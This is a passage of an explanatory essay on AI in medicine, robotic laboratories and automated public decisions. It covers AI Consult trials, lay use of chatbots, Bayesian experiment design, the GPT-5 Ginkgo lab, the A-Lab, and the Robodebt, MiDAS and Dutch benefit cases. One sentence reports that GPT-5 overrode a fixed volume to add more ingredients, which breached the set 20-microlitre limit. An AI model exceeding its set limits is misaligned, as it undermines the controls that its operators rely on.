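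The study also included a phone call to patients eight days later to ask how they were. In the AI group, 3.8% said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. The difference was not statistically significant, and about 60% of patients did not answer the call.

### Better records, similar outcomes

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026) reports the larger test of patient outcomes. It was a cluster-randomised trial, which assigned each officer's patients as a group rather than individually. Between April and July 2025, the trial enrolled 9,691 patients of 103 officers at 16 clinics. AI Consult again ran on GPT-4o, in a version from May 2025.

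The main measure was treatment failure within 14 days, meaning that a patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned emergency or higher-level care, or had a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis or death. This happened to 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with AI Consult and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without.

Those raw figures make the tool look slightly harmful, but the clinics contributed very unevenly to the two groups. Zimmerman supplied 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the comparison group, while Pipeline supplied 90 and 585. If failures were more common at clinics like Zimmerman, the raw comparison would make the tool look worse than it is. After adjustment for clinic and officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI Consult (95% confidence interval, 45% lower to 8% higher). In absolute terms, the trial is compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000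 patients to one more.

The trial neither showed a benefit nor ruled one out. Its designers had planned it to detect a halving of treatment failure, from 2% to 1%, which was very optimistic. If every failure stemmed from a diagnostic error, and the tool cut failures by the same 16% as it cut diagnostic errors in the earlier study, failures would drop from 20 per 1,000 patients to about 17. Detecting that drop would take more than 80,000 patients, on the trial's own assumptions about statistical power and clustering.

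The records did improve with AI Consult. A panel of family physicians reviewed 2,000 visits, and the odds of a better rating were about 70% higher for the diagnosis, the notes and the treatment plan. It's less clear how much the tool changed what officers did. The trial found no significant difference in correct antibiotic use, prescribing for malaria, or the diagnosis and treatment of high blood pressure. Officers could copy the model's suggestions into their notes, so some of the improvement may have been only in the writing.

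A two-week trial could miss real improvements in care. About 60% of the patients had a fever or an infection, and many such illnesses clear up regardless of what the officer writes down. Judging by the error figures from the 2025 study, physicians found a diagnostic error in about a third of visits without the tool, yet only about 2% of patients in the trial had a treatment failure. Most of the errors that reviewers find on paper evidently do no harm that a patient would notice within 14 days. Other errors do harm only long after such a short trial has ended. Undiagnosed high blood pressure, for example, may cause a stroke ten years later.

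Officers followed the model's advice fully in only 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel examined 1,000 red alerts and rated the advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 92% of them, and as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 4%. Officers seem to have accepted too little of the advice, the reverse of automation bias.

The comparison group may also have benefited from AI Consult. The earlier rollout ended on 18 April 2025 and the trial began in the same clinics on 22 April, so some officers in the comparison group had probably used the tool a few weeks before. The 2025 study found that officers with the tool triggered fewer red alerts over time, and those habits could have lasted. Agweyu and colleagues also point out that Penda already audits its care closely, so it had less room to improve than a weaker clinic would have.

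Reviewers linked none of the 33 deaths and hospital admissions to the tool. This is reassuring about frequent harm but provides little evidence about rare harm, since simulations suggested that detecting modest differences in rare events such as these would take more than 100,000 patients. At present, the case for AI Consult is mostly its low cost. The model cost about $0.04 per patient, and spending on antibiotics was about $0.15 lower. That saving comes from an analysis the researchers added afterwards, which excludes the cost of building and running the system.

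### When patients ask the model themselves

Clinical officers know which symptoms to ask about, and AI Consult reads their notes directly, whereas someone at home with a headache has to decide what to type. Bean, Payne and colleagues tested how well LLMs help people in that position in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, published in February 2026.

Researchers gave 1,298 UK adults written scenarios and asked them to imagine being the patient. In one, a 20-year-old student develops a sudden, very severe headache at the cinema. Participants had to name the conditions they suspected and choose what to do, on a five-step scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3, Cohere's Command R+, or whatever they would normally use, which for most meant an internet search or their own knowledge.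 Each group produced 600 responses. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

| Model | Named a relevant condition, given the full scenario | Mentioned one in conversation with a participant | Chose the best action, given the full scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

Participants who consulted a model named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases. Participants without a model had 1.76 times the odds of naming one. The groups did not differ significantly in deciding what to do, and about 43% of all their answers to that question were right. People in every group tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

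The table shows that accuracy first fell during the conversations, where models that almost always recognised the condition from the full scenario mentioned it only about two-thirds of the time. This was often because they never received all the relevant information. The researchers read 30 conversations and found that the participant's first message left out important information in 16 of them. Only seven of those 16 participants supplied more symptoms later. Others asked narrow questions, such as whether the problem could be related to stress, which steered the model away from the answer.

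The models also made mistakes. Two people used very similar words to describe the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain that needs emergency treatment. The models correctly told one to seek emergency care but told the other to lie down in a dark room.

Participants then had trouble picking out the good suggestions. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were relevant. In participants' final answers, 38.7% of the conditions were relevant, little better than if they had chosen at random from the models' suggestions. A doctor might have dismissed the weaker suggestions, but participants had little to go on except how the answer sounded. One explained their choice by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

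The usual tests of medical chatbots would have missed most of this. In several scenarios, a model answered more than 80% of related medical exam questions correctly, while fewer than 20% of the people using it got the scenario right. The researchers also replaced the participants with a second language model playing the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, but their results on particular scenarios did not predict how real people would do.

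The study's participants were paid £2.25 to imagine an illness, and someone in real pain might give more detail or be too frightened to think clearly. The conversations took place between August and October 2024, and all three models are now old. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical tests but say it is unclear whether their users would do better. A model that asked good follow-up questions, as a doctor does, could recover much of the missing information. Helping people choose between its suggestions is a separate problem, and more medical knowledge would not necessarily solve it.

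### What a correct answer has to change

A correct diagnosis helps a patient only if the doctor or patient believes it and acts differently because of it. That action must also improve the course of the illness enough to outweigh any harm from extra tests and treatment.

Doctors can lose much of a model's advantage at the first of these steps. On the six unpublished diagnostic cases that Brodeur and colleagues reused from earlier research, GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92%. Physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76%, only two points more than physicians without it. Scores on written cases cannot justify letting the model decide alone, because they don't measure the work of collecting the facts or the harm done by wrong answers.

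Trials have to measure the effect on patients directly, and emergency departments are a better place to run them than primary care. Most primary care patients recover anyway, so a trial there would have to be very large to detect the benefit of even a useful tool. Emergency departments see more patients for whom a wrong diagnosis does serious harm within days, and o1's lead over physicians was widest at triage, so a trial there could be much smaller and still give a clear answer. It would need to include patients who were sent home, and to count unnecessary tests and admissions as well as missed diagnoses.

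## AI that chooses the next experiment

Scientists usually have far more possible experiments to choose from than they have the budget to run. For example, a mixture of ten ingredients, each at one of five concentrations, has almost ten million versions. A robot that tested 10,000 of them a day would need nearly three years to try them all. Software that plans experiments is designed to find the few that are worth running.

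### How much an experiment is likely to teach

One way to rank experiments is by how much information each is expected to give. According to *Bayesian Adaptive Exploration*, the statistician Dennis Lindley described this approach in 1956. *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* (Rainforth, Foster and colleagues, 2023) sets out its current form.

The scientist first assigns a probability to each possible answer. Entropy measures how uncertain those probabilities leave her. It is zero when she is sure of one answer, and one bit when two answers are equally likely. For two answers with probabilities p and 1 − p, the formula is:

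entropy = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

For each possible result of an experiment, the software calculates the updated probabilities and the remaining entropy. The expected information gain is the current entropy minus the average remaining entropy, with each result weighted by its probability.

Suppose a reaction has failed, and a chemist thinks a furnace that was too cool and a contaminated ingredient are equally likely causes. She can run only one of three tests.

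| Test | Chance of a positive result if the furnace was too cool | Chance if an ingredient was contaminated | Entropy left | Expected information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 10% | 0.47 bits | 0.53 bits |
| B | 60% | 40% | 0.97 bits | 0.03 bits |
| C | 50% | 50% | 1 bit | 0 |

A positive result from test A makes the cool furnace 90% likely, and a negative result makes contamination 90% likely. Either way, 0.47 bits of the original one bit of uncertainty remain. A result from test B makes one explanation 60% likely and the other 40%, so she would have to run it at least 19 times to expect as much information as from one run of test A. All three tests come out positive half the time, so their results are equally hard to predict, but some tests are more informative because their results depend more strongly on the true explanation.

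The gain also depends on what she already believes. If she were 99% sure that the furnace was the cause, the gain from test A would be only about 0.025 bits.

In a series of experiments, the software repeats the calculation after every result. Rainforth and colleagues say this usually works better than fixing the whole series in advance, but it can take a lot of computing. When a result can be any number rather than just positive or negative, the software has to simulate many possible results, then run more simulations to work out what each would imply. With the basic method, halving the typical error takes about eight times as much computation, versus four times for an ordinary simulated average. Newer methods have made this much more manageable.

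Faster computers don't help if the model behind the calculation is wrong. If the chemist's reaction failed for a third reason she never considered, the software would still rank the three tests, and the ranking might be useless. Rainforth and colleagues accept that simple rules of thumb can do better when nobody can build an accurate model.

### Looking for the best recipe

Often a chemist mainly wants a recipe that works well, not an understanding of all the others. Bayesian optimisation is a method for finding one in few experiments. It first fits a surrogate model, a statistical stand-in for the real experiment, to the results so far. The surrogate predicts the outcome of every untested recipe and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction, which is smaller near recipes the laboratory has tried. A selection rule combines the prediction and its uncertainty into a score. The laboratory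 runs the recipe with the highest score, adds the result to the data and fits the surrogate again.

A simple selection rule adds the uncertainty to the prediction, as in this invented example.

| Recipe | Predicted yield | Uncertainty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 2 | 82 |
| B | 75 | 10 | 85 |
| C | 50 | 15 | 65 |

The rule picks B, which might be better than A. Software that always took the highest prediction would pick A and could spend the whole budget on small variations of the first decent recipe. Software designed to gain as much information as possible about all the recipes would pick C, because C is the recipe it has the least information about, even though C is unlikely to be the best.

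Rainforth and colleagues treat Bayesian optimisation as a special case of their approach, in which the goal is to learn which recipe is best. This focus saves experiments, but by the end the surrogate is usually accurate near the best recipe and poor elsewhere. A chemist who wants to know why the recipe works may therefore need a different set of experiments.

### GPT-5 in a robotic laboratory

In closed-loop experimentation, robots run the chosen experiment and its result shapes the next choice. A much-discussed example came in February 2026 from OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, a Boston company that builds robotic laboratories. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues describe using the language model GPT-5 to search for a cheaper form of cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins without living cells in a mixture of DNA, chemicals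 and lysate (the contents of broken-open bacteria). The test protein glows green, so a machine can measure the yield from the brightness.

GPT-5 wrote a batch of recipes, and software checked them. Robots mixed each recipe in four tiny wells, left it to react, usually for 20 hours, and measured the glow. GPT-5 then received the results, wrote its interpretation in a laboratory notebook and produced the next batch. In the first round it had no results and had to rely on what it had learned in training.

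After six rounds, the best recipe cost $422 per gram of protein, 40% less than the $698 reported by Michael Jewett's laboratory at Stanford University. The yield was 27% higher, at 3.04 grams per litre compared with 2.39. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) reports more than 36,000 recipes over the six rounds. That seems to be the total for the whole project, because Smith and colleagues count 29,527 recipes on 480 plates in the six rounds.

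The software check compared every design with a list of available ingredients, the permitted volumes and the required controls, and rejected any the robots could not carry out. Enough designs failed that the team had GPT-5 produce twice as many as they needed.

Two of the 480 plates were still badly flawed. In one, GPT-5 overrode a fixed volume to make room for more ingredients, and the mixture exceeded the 20-microlitre limit. This is probably the incident in Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology*, in which the model specified a negative amount of water and Ginkgo's technicians ran the experiment anyway at a slightly larger volume. The team then tightened the check. In the other, GPT-5 converted units incorrectly and filled every well with only glucose and ribose, which produced no protein. Both errors were obvious, but a subtler one,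 such as the wrong amount of a single salt, would have looked like an ordinary poor recipe, so there may have been more.

In the first three rounds, Smith and colleagues also had a second language model play the head of a laboratory and score the designs before they were tested. Some of the best recipes came from designs with low scores, and costs kept falling in two later rounds without any scoring. The measurements seem to have been more useful than the critic's scores for telling good designs from bad ones, though human experts might have been better critics.

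### Where the saving came from

People did much of the work. Buntz (2026) reports in *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark* that they chose the problem, the goal and the limits on what GPT-5 could vary. Ginkgo's staff also wrote the robots' instructions and prepared and loaded the ingredients. When GPT-5 wrote in its notes that copies of the same recipe differed by more than 40%, staff reworked the ingredients until the typical variation fell to 17%. They also bought many of the extra ingredients GPT-5 asked for.

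The biggest improvement came in the fourth round, when the team gave GPT-5 internet access, data analysis tools, more detailed results and the Stanford paper with the recipe to beat. Ginkgo also switched to a better DNA template and better lysate in that round, so nobody can say how much each change contributed. Jewett called the resulting recipe "broadly similar" to his own. But GPT-5 had already suggested replacing one expensive group of ingredients with a cheaper one before it saw his paper, and that swap was central to his result. This is good evidence that the model contributed more than a lucky search would have.

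The cost per gram of protein fell because each litre of the mixture became cheaper and yielded more protein. The price per litre fell from $1,676 to about $1,283. More than half of that fall must have come from using less lysate and DNA, because together they made up over 90% of the older recipe's cost. Ginkgo's standard protocol fixed the amounts of both, so GPT-5 deserves little credit for this part of the saving. It did find recipes that yielded more protein with less lysate and DNA, although the improved quality of both ingredients probably helped.

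The headline figures also come from experiments done by hand. Staff repeated the most promising recipes in small tubes, where more oxygen reaches the mixture. The cheapest recipe yielded 3.04 grams per litre in tubes but only 0.29 on the robots' plates. The Stanford figures came from tubes too, so the comparison is fair in that respect, but they were published by another laboratory and not measured in a side-by-side test. The six leading recipes cost between $422 and $470 per gram in tubes, so the saving is unlikely to be due to one lucky measurement.

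It's less clear how well the recipes would work elsewhere. The team tried one recipe on 12 other proteins. Six reached amounts visible with a standard laboratory method, and nine were detectable with a tagging test. OpenAI acknowledges that the study optimised one protein in one system. All the authors are current or former employees of the two companies, which paid for the work. An independent laboratory could resolve much of this uncertainty by testing the best recipes and the Stanford recipe with the same batch of lysate.

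### The A-Lab's new materials

Ginkgo's robots measured a simple glow, but when results are harder to interpret, automation can multiply findings that nobody has properly checked. This happened with the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California. In a November 2023 paper originally titled *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*, its team claimed to have made 41 new compounds from 58 attempts in 17 days.

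The corrected version of *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) describes how the system worked. Models trained on published recipes chose the starting powders and the temperature. Robots mixed the powders, baked them and took an X-ray diffraction pattern of the product, a series of peaks that depends on how its atoms are arranged. Software used the pattern to estimate how much of the sample was the target compound. If the estimate was less than half, an algorithm used the by-products to choose a better recipe.

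In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) examined each claimed compound, including two that the A-Lab had made with human help, and concluded that none was new.

The most common problem was disorder. Sodium chloride and potassium chloride, for example, can form a single crystal in which sodium and potassium atoms are scattered at random over the same positions. The database of calculated structures that supplied the A-Lab's targets cannot represent such a mixture, so it lists ordered arrangements in which each element has its own positions. An ordered version may look like a new compound in the database, while the furnace produces the disordered version that chemists already know. The two versions can have almost identical X-ray patterns when the elements that mix have similar numbers of electrons. Leeman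 and colleagues thought this confusion probably explained two-thirds of the claimed successes.

Leeman and colleagues also criticised the reasoning. A good match between the pattern and the target does not prove that a new material was made, because a mixture of known compounds may fit just as well. A chemist who claims a new material has to rule out such mixtures, and Leeman and colleagues thought the A-Lab's automated analysis was not yet reliable enough to do this.

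In an *Author Correction* published in 2026, Szymanski and colleagues wrote that they had meant "new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science". They had rechecked the X-ray patterns by hand and confirmed 36 of 40 reported successes; the other four were inconclusive. They also removed one compound that was in the system's training data. The corrected paper counts a target as made even if the product is partly disordered, so a compound chemists already knew can be a success. The correction narrows the disagreement with the critics but gives up the claim that the compounds were new to science, which had attracted much of the attention.

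The robots made the samples in 17 days, but correcting the paper took more than two years. The corrected version in PubMed Central, a public archive of research papers, still carries a summary line about "41 novel compounds". Juelsholt (2025) said in a November talk, *Continued Challenges in High-Throughput Materials Predictions*, that newer prediction tools still often make the underlying mistake of identifying known disordered materials as new ordered ones.

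The main problem with the A-Lab was what its team concluded from the results, not its choice of experiments, since the lab did make many of its targets in some form.

### Results from university laboratories

Academic groups have also published closed-loop results in scientific journals. In May 2026, researchers at North Carolina State University and Brown University described PoLARIS, a platform that makes lead-free light-emitting nanomaterials. Asharq Al-Awsat's *حين يختار المختبر تجربته التالية… الذكاء الاصطناعي يدخل صميم الاكتشاف* reports that PoLARIS ran 120 experiments in 12 hours and made the materials brighter. The scientists chose the starting materials and the property to improve. An algorithm then varied the proportions, temperature and reaction time.

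A team from Argonne National Laboratory and the University of Chicago gave people a larger role. Its software monitors a robotic laboratory's progress and alerts the researchers when performance declines, and they decide whether to change the strategy or the range of recipes. This resembles review by exception, but the software refers the direction of the search to a person instead of a single case. According to the University of Chicago's *‘AI advisor’ helps scientists steer autonomous labs*, the team produced a polymer that conducted ions and electrons 150% better than those made with the previous leading technique, and identified two factors that explained the improvement.

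Researchers at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden built a system to study how yeast responds to chemical stress. The system searched about 60,000 recorded facts about yeast for logical rules and combined these with laboratory measurements to produce 1,933 hypotheses. The researchers chose this method over letting a language model reason freely about the literature, because such models can make unsupported claims. A language model did help to design the experiments and translated them into instructions for the robots, though people still did some of the physical work. The Brighter Side of News' *Scientists build an AI that can propose experiments, run them and learn* reports that the researchers selected hypotheses about five amino acids for testing. One finding was that the compound aminoadipate partly protects yeast from formic acid.

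These laboratory results show that the method works on quite different problems, but they don't show how much the software's choices mattered. To measure that, a study has to compare them with random choices, or with an experienced scientist's choices, over the same number of experiments. Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, accepts that laboratories have confirmed several findings from AI systems but calls the full cycle of hypothesis, experiment and revised hypothesis "still often anecdotal". She contrasts biology, where tests are slow and expensive and often give only part of the answer, with mathematics, where software can check a proposed solution almost instantly and at almost no cost.

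### Why each experiment needs less review

Reviewing each of GPT-5's 29,527 recipes for one minute would have taken a person 492 hours, or about 12 working weeks, and the benefit would have been small. At the older recipe's prices, a full plate holds about $13 worth of mixture, so the two flawed plates wasted little apart from some robot time. Unlike the errors in the Child Benefit case, they left no family without income. Both errors also showed up in the results, and the team could fix the cause. Reviewing every step in advance is hard to justify when a mistake does so little harm and is found so quickly.

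Replication, or repeating an experiment to see whether the result holds, is a further check that matters more as the number of experiments grows. If 5% of useless recipes look good by chance, a team that tests 20 useless recipes will see about one false success, while robots that test 30,000 will see about 1,500. Repeating the test on those 1,500 would leave about 75, and a third test would leave about four.

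This works only if the errors are independent. Four copies of a recipe on the same plate can reveal sloppy pipetting, but not a bad batch of lysate that affects all four. Running the A-Lab's software on the same samples again would probably have produced the same wrong answers. The critics used a different method and different assumptions, and could do much of the work from the existing X-ray data. Publishing raw data therefore makes a laboratory's mistakes much easier to find.

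Replication doesn't recover good recipes that the first test wrongly rejects, because nobody repeats them. Some were probably lost this way early in the Ginkgo study, when copies of the same recipe differed by more than 40%. A laboratory can retest a few rejected recipes to estimate how often this happens, but the loss rarely justifies doing much more than that.

Human review is most useful just before a laboratory announces a result that other people will rely on. The A-Lab tried 353 recipes but reported only about 40 successes, which a chemist could have checked by hand before publication. Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* reports that the A-Lab now works at roughly 100 times the speed of a human researcher. Unless checking speeds up too, the laboratory will have to be more selective about which results it announces.

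### Hazardous work

Some experiments can do harm before anyone measures the result, and repeating them repeats the danger. They may involve explosive or toxic mixtures, or dangerous organisms that could infect people outside the laboratory. A software check like Ginkgo's is not enough, because it tests whether the robots can carry out a design, not whether the design is safe.

People can still control much of the risk without reading every design. GPT-5 could use only the ingredients on Ginkgo's list, and staff had to obtain anything new. A laboratory can use the same arrangement for safety by letting software choose only from ingredients a chemist has approved. But two substances that are harmless separately may be dangerous together, so the chemist also has to approve combinations and conditions, or review each design that uses unapproved ones.

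Some experiments are dangerous because of the knowledge they produce. OpenAI says its study shows that models can improve laboratory procedures, and that this may have implications for biosecurity. It assesses those implications under its own risk framework. An experiment that helps someone cause harm may go as planned, so no failed test or replication would give a warning. Someone has to consider the purpose of the work before it starts. This is harder when the customer is far away. In March 2026, Ginkgo opened a service that lets researchers anywhere submit experiments to its robots, starting at $39 per run.

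### Trials on volunteers

The design of a clinical trial determines who may take part, what dose they receive, how many get the older treatment and when the trial stops. In an adaptive trial, some of these choices change as results arrive. For example, a statistical model might drop a dose that isn't working or assign more patients to the treatment that seems better. Rainforth and colleagues note that the US Food and Drug Administration issued guidance on adaptive trials in 2019, and they list the earlier lack of guidance as one reason scientists have been slow to adopt Bayesian design.

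Expected information gain ignores harm to volunteers. If researchers want to find the dose at which side effects begin, the most informative dose may be one that makes some people ill. A designer can use a different goal, such as one that subtracts points for side effects. But someone then has to decide how many points to subtract for a case of liver damage, and collecting more data about the drug will not settle that decision.

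The interests of patients in the trial can also conflict with those of future patients. Suppose drug A helps 60% of patients and drug B helps 40%, though nobody knows this yet, and 200 people take part. If half receive each drug, about 100 benefit. If the software assigns more patients to A as results favor it, and 150 people end up receiving A, about 110 benefit. But the uneven split makes the comparison between the drugs less precise. With that split, the trial would need about 267 people to match the precision of the equal one, so future patients would wait longer for a firm answer.

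An ethics committee (in the United States, an institutional review board) examines a trial before the first volunteer joins. In an adaptive trial, later choices depend on results that do not exist yet, so the committee reviews the rules for making those choices, such as the highest permitted dose and the conditions for stopping. Many larger trials also have an independent monitoring committee, which looks at the results as they accumulate and can recommend an early stop.

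AI could help to design clinical trials by simulating thousands of possible versions and finding one that needs fewer volunteers, sparing people unnecessary risk. But a faulty simulation could lead to a trial that gives volunteers too high a dose or enrols too few of them to answer its question. A second trial might reveal the mistake, but it would put new volunteers at risk and would not help anyone harmed by the first.

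## Automated decisions on benefits, bail and health insurance

Governments and insurers automate decisions about people because they have more cases than their staff can handle, and laboratories automate experiments for much the same reason. Several of the best-known failures in automated decisions came from simple arithmetic or strict rules, and machine learning played a smaller part in them than people often assume.

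| System | What it decided or predicted | Method | Human role before the decision took effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt, Australia | Whether someone owed welfare money | Fixed rule | Little or none |
| MiDAS, Michigan | Whether a claimant had committed fraud | Fixed rules, as far as is known | None in over 20,000 cases, some in about 28,000 |
| Dutch childcare benefits | Which claims to investigate | Machine learning | Officials reviewed the flagged claims |
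| nH Predict, US | How long a patient will need nursing care | Prediction from past patients' records | Disputed in court |
| New York bail model | Whether a defendant would miss court | Machine learning | None, because researchers only simulated its use |
| COMPAS, US | Whether a defendant would reoffend | Statistical score | A judge decided |

### Robodebt

Robodebt was an Australian scheme to recover welfare overpayments going back to the 2010–11 financial year. People on benefits reported their earnings every fortnight, because each payment depended on what they had earned in that fortnight. Software compared these reports with the tax office's annual figure, and people were asked to explain any difference. If someone didn't reply, or no longer had the payslips, the system could divide the annual figure evenly across the year and treat the average as that person's real fortnightly income.

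Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, loses her job and claims benefits for the other half. She correctly reports no earnings while she is on benefits. Her tax record shows A$26,000, which averages A$1,000 over 26 fortnights, so every one of her benefit fortnights looks falsely declared. To see what that does to her, assume a full benefit of A$600 that falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$150. (These benefit rules are invented and simpler than the real ones.)

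| | What happened | What averaging implies |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings in each benefit fortnight | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit due | A$600 | A$175 |
| Benefit paid | A$600 | A$600 |
| Overpayment per fortnight | A$0 | A$425 |
| Debt after 13 fortnights | A$0 | A$5,525 |

The annual total is correct, but averaging moves part of it from the months when she had a job to the months when she was claiming benefits. People usually claim benefits because their earnings have dropped, so the errors tended to go against them. The method is accurate only for someone who earns the same amount all year. The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, by an expert who reported to the official inquiry, singles out students as a group poorly suited to the method, because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide.

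Between July 2015 and November 2019, the government raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. It collected less than half of that. The New Daily (2023) reports that the government wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, or about A$2,000 each. The inquiry heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

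Robodebt lasted so long partly because it made recipients do the checking. Before the scheme, department staff had usually asked employers for missing pay details. Under Robodebt, recipients had to find those details themselves, sometimes for a job that had ended five years earlier. If they didn't, the department treated that as grounds for a debt.

Some people appealed and won. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* says numerous first-tier tribunal decisions rejected income averaging while the scheme was running. But such a decision settles one person's debt and doesn't oblige the department to recalculate anyone else's. Public criticism was heavy by the end of 2016, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's financial regulator, yet the government kept raising debts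 from averaging alone until November 2019. The Federal Court ruled the scheme unlawful that year, and a A$1.2 billion settlement followed in 2020.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme concluded in its July 2023 report that averaging, as the department used it, was neither accurate nor lawful. In the preface, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), Commissioner Catherine Holmes called averaging without other evidence a "patently unreliable methodology". Witnesses told the inquiry that officials had ignored serious questions about whether the scheme was legal.

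Reviewing each debt beforehand would have prevented this only if the reviewers had the power to reject the averaging rule itself. An official who just checked that the software had divided A$26,000 by 26 correctly would have approved the debt. The rule needed one competent review before launch, which would have cost far less than 400,000 reviews of individual cases.

### MiDAS and the two error rates

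The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) handled unemployment benefits, and it accused people of fraud as well as claiming money back. According to Government Technology, it operated without human backup from 1 October 2013 to 7 August 2015 and decided cases dating back as far as 2007. The state has not published its exact process, but Undark's *Government's Use of Algorithm Serves Up False Fraud Charges* pieces together the main steps from court documents and interviews with lawyers:

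1. The software searched employers' and claimants' records and flagged possible fraud.
2. It sent a questionnaire to the claimant's mailbox on the benefits website and allowed ten days for a reply.
3. It then sent a letter telling the claimant of the fraud charge.
4. After a 30-day appeal period, it began taking money from the claimant's wages and tax refunds.

Someone who had stopped claiming years earlier had little reason to check that mailbox, so a person who never saw the questions could end up in the same position as one who couldn't answer them.

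Northern Express describes a claimant named Martin who had a part-time job that paid her every two weeks. She reported half of each payment as her weekly income. Her employer had reported what she actually earned each week, and the figures did not match. MiDAS treated this as fraud, although a mismatch between two records cannot show that anyone meant to deceive. It took her a year and a half to clear her name, and she learned the details of the accusation only at the end.

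The state later reviewed many of the fraud findings. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) and the Associated Press (2017) report the results for cases the computer had decided alone. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gives interim results for cases with "some level of staff involvement".

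| How the agency made the finding | Findings reviewed | Overturned | Share overturned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 22,427 | About 20,900 | 93% |
| Computer with some staff involvement | 14,454 | 6,872 | 47.5% |

Human involvement may not be what halved the error rate, because nobody assigned cases to the two groups at random. If staff mostly handled cases in which the claimant had replied or the evidence of fraud was stronger, the second group would have had fewer errors even if the staff had added nothing. The second row also covers only about half of the 28,000 cases in that group, and the agency may not have reviewed the two groups by the same standard.

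The second row is still evidence against relying on this sort of human involvement, since nearly half of the findings involving staff were wrong. In 72% of those reversals, the agency had averaged quarterly wage figures, much as Robodebt averaged annual ones. Staff who accepted the average would have repeated the computer's mistake, even if they read the rest of the file carefully.

The University of Michigan (2024) reports that about 40,000 people were wrongly accused and that those in the resulting lawsuit waited nearly nine years for a $20 million settlement. The 93% figure applies only to the computer-only cases, not to every accusation MiDAS made. The agency also had trouble seeing its own errors. Its penalty and interest fund grew from $3 million to more than $69 million in about a year, and false accusations that nobody contested added to that total just as true ones did.

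### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

In the Netherlands, officials reviewed flagged claims for childcare benefit, but tens of thousands of parents were still harmed. The tax authority paid the benefit in advance and investigated some claims afterwards. From 2013 it gave applications a risk score using a machine-learning model trained on past claims marked correct or incorrect. It sent the highest-scoring applications to an official. The model's inputs included whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that the official received no explanation of why a claim had scored highly, which left little basis for disagreeing with the score. In 2020 the Dutch Data Protection Authority found the tax authority's use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory.

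Uneven checking can also skew a model like this. Suppose two groups each make 10,000 claims, and 5% of each group's claims contain errors. If officials check 20% of the first group's claims and 5% of the second's, they will find about 100 errors in the first group and 25 in the second. A model trained on those findings, with every unchecked claim counted as correct, would rate the first group as four times as risky, which would lead officials to check that group even more.

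The score determined who faced an investigation, but a separate rule caused much of the harm. The tax authority read the law strictly, so a parent who could not account for a small part of the childcare costs could lose the entire benefit. The country's highest administrative court upheld this reading until 2019. A family that had received €10,000 and could not prove it had paid a €200 contribution might have to repay all €10,000. Some families owed tens of thousands of euros. A parliamentary inquiry called the affair an "unprecedented injustice" in December 2020, and the government resigned the following month.

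Removing nationality from the model would have spread the investigations more fairly, but the penalty would still have been unfair. Even an official who reviewed files carefully could not have corrected that as long as the rule did not allow the repayment to be proportionate to the mistake.

### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

The American dispute over nH Predict is still in court, so most claims about it are allegations. Medicare is the US public insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over, and Medicare Advantage plans are private plans that provide its benefits. When a patient leaves hospital for a skilled nursing facility, the plan decides whether to pay for the stay and for how long. naviHealth, a UnitedHealth Group subsidiary, manages these stays for UnitedHealth's plans and others.

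*No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, from HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of the insurance industry, sets out the claims in the lawsuit. The plaintiffs say that UnitedHealth used a tool called nH Predict in place of doctors' judgement. The tool compares a new patient with about six million others in a database and estimates how many days of care that person should need. The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old who fractured his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealth stopped paying for his rehabilitation after about 19 days, and his family paid for nearly a year of care until he died.

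According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*, the health news site STAT reported that internal documents showed managers telling clinical employees to keep stays within 1% of the predicted length. For a 20-day prediction, that is less than five hours either way. If the report is accurate, requiring a doctor's signature on each denial would have given patients limited protection.

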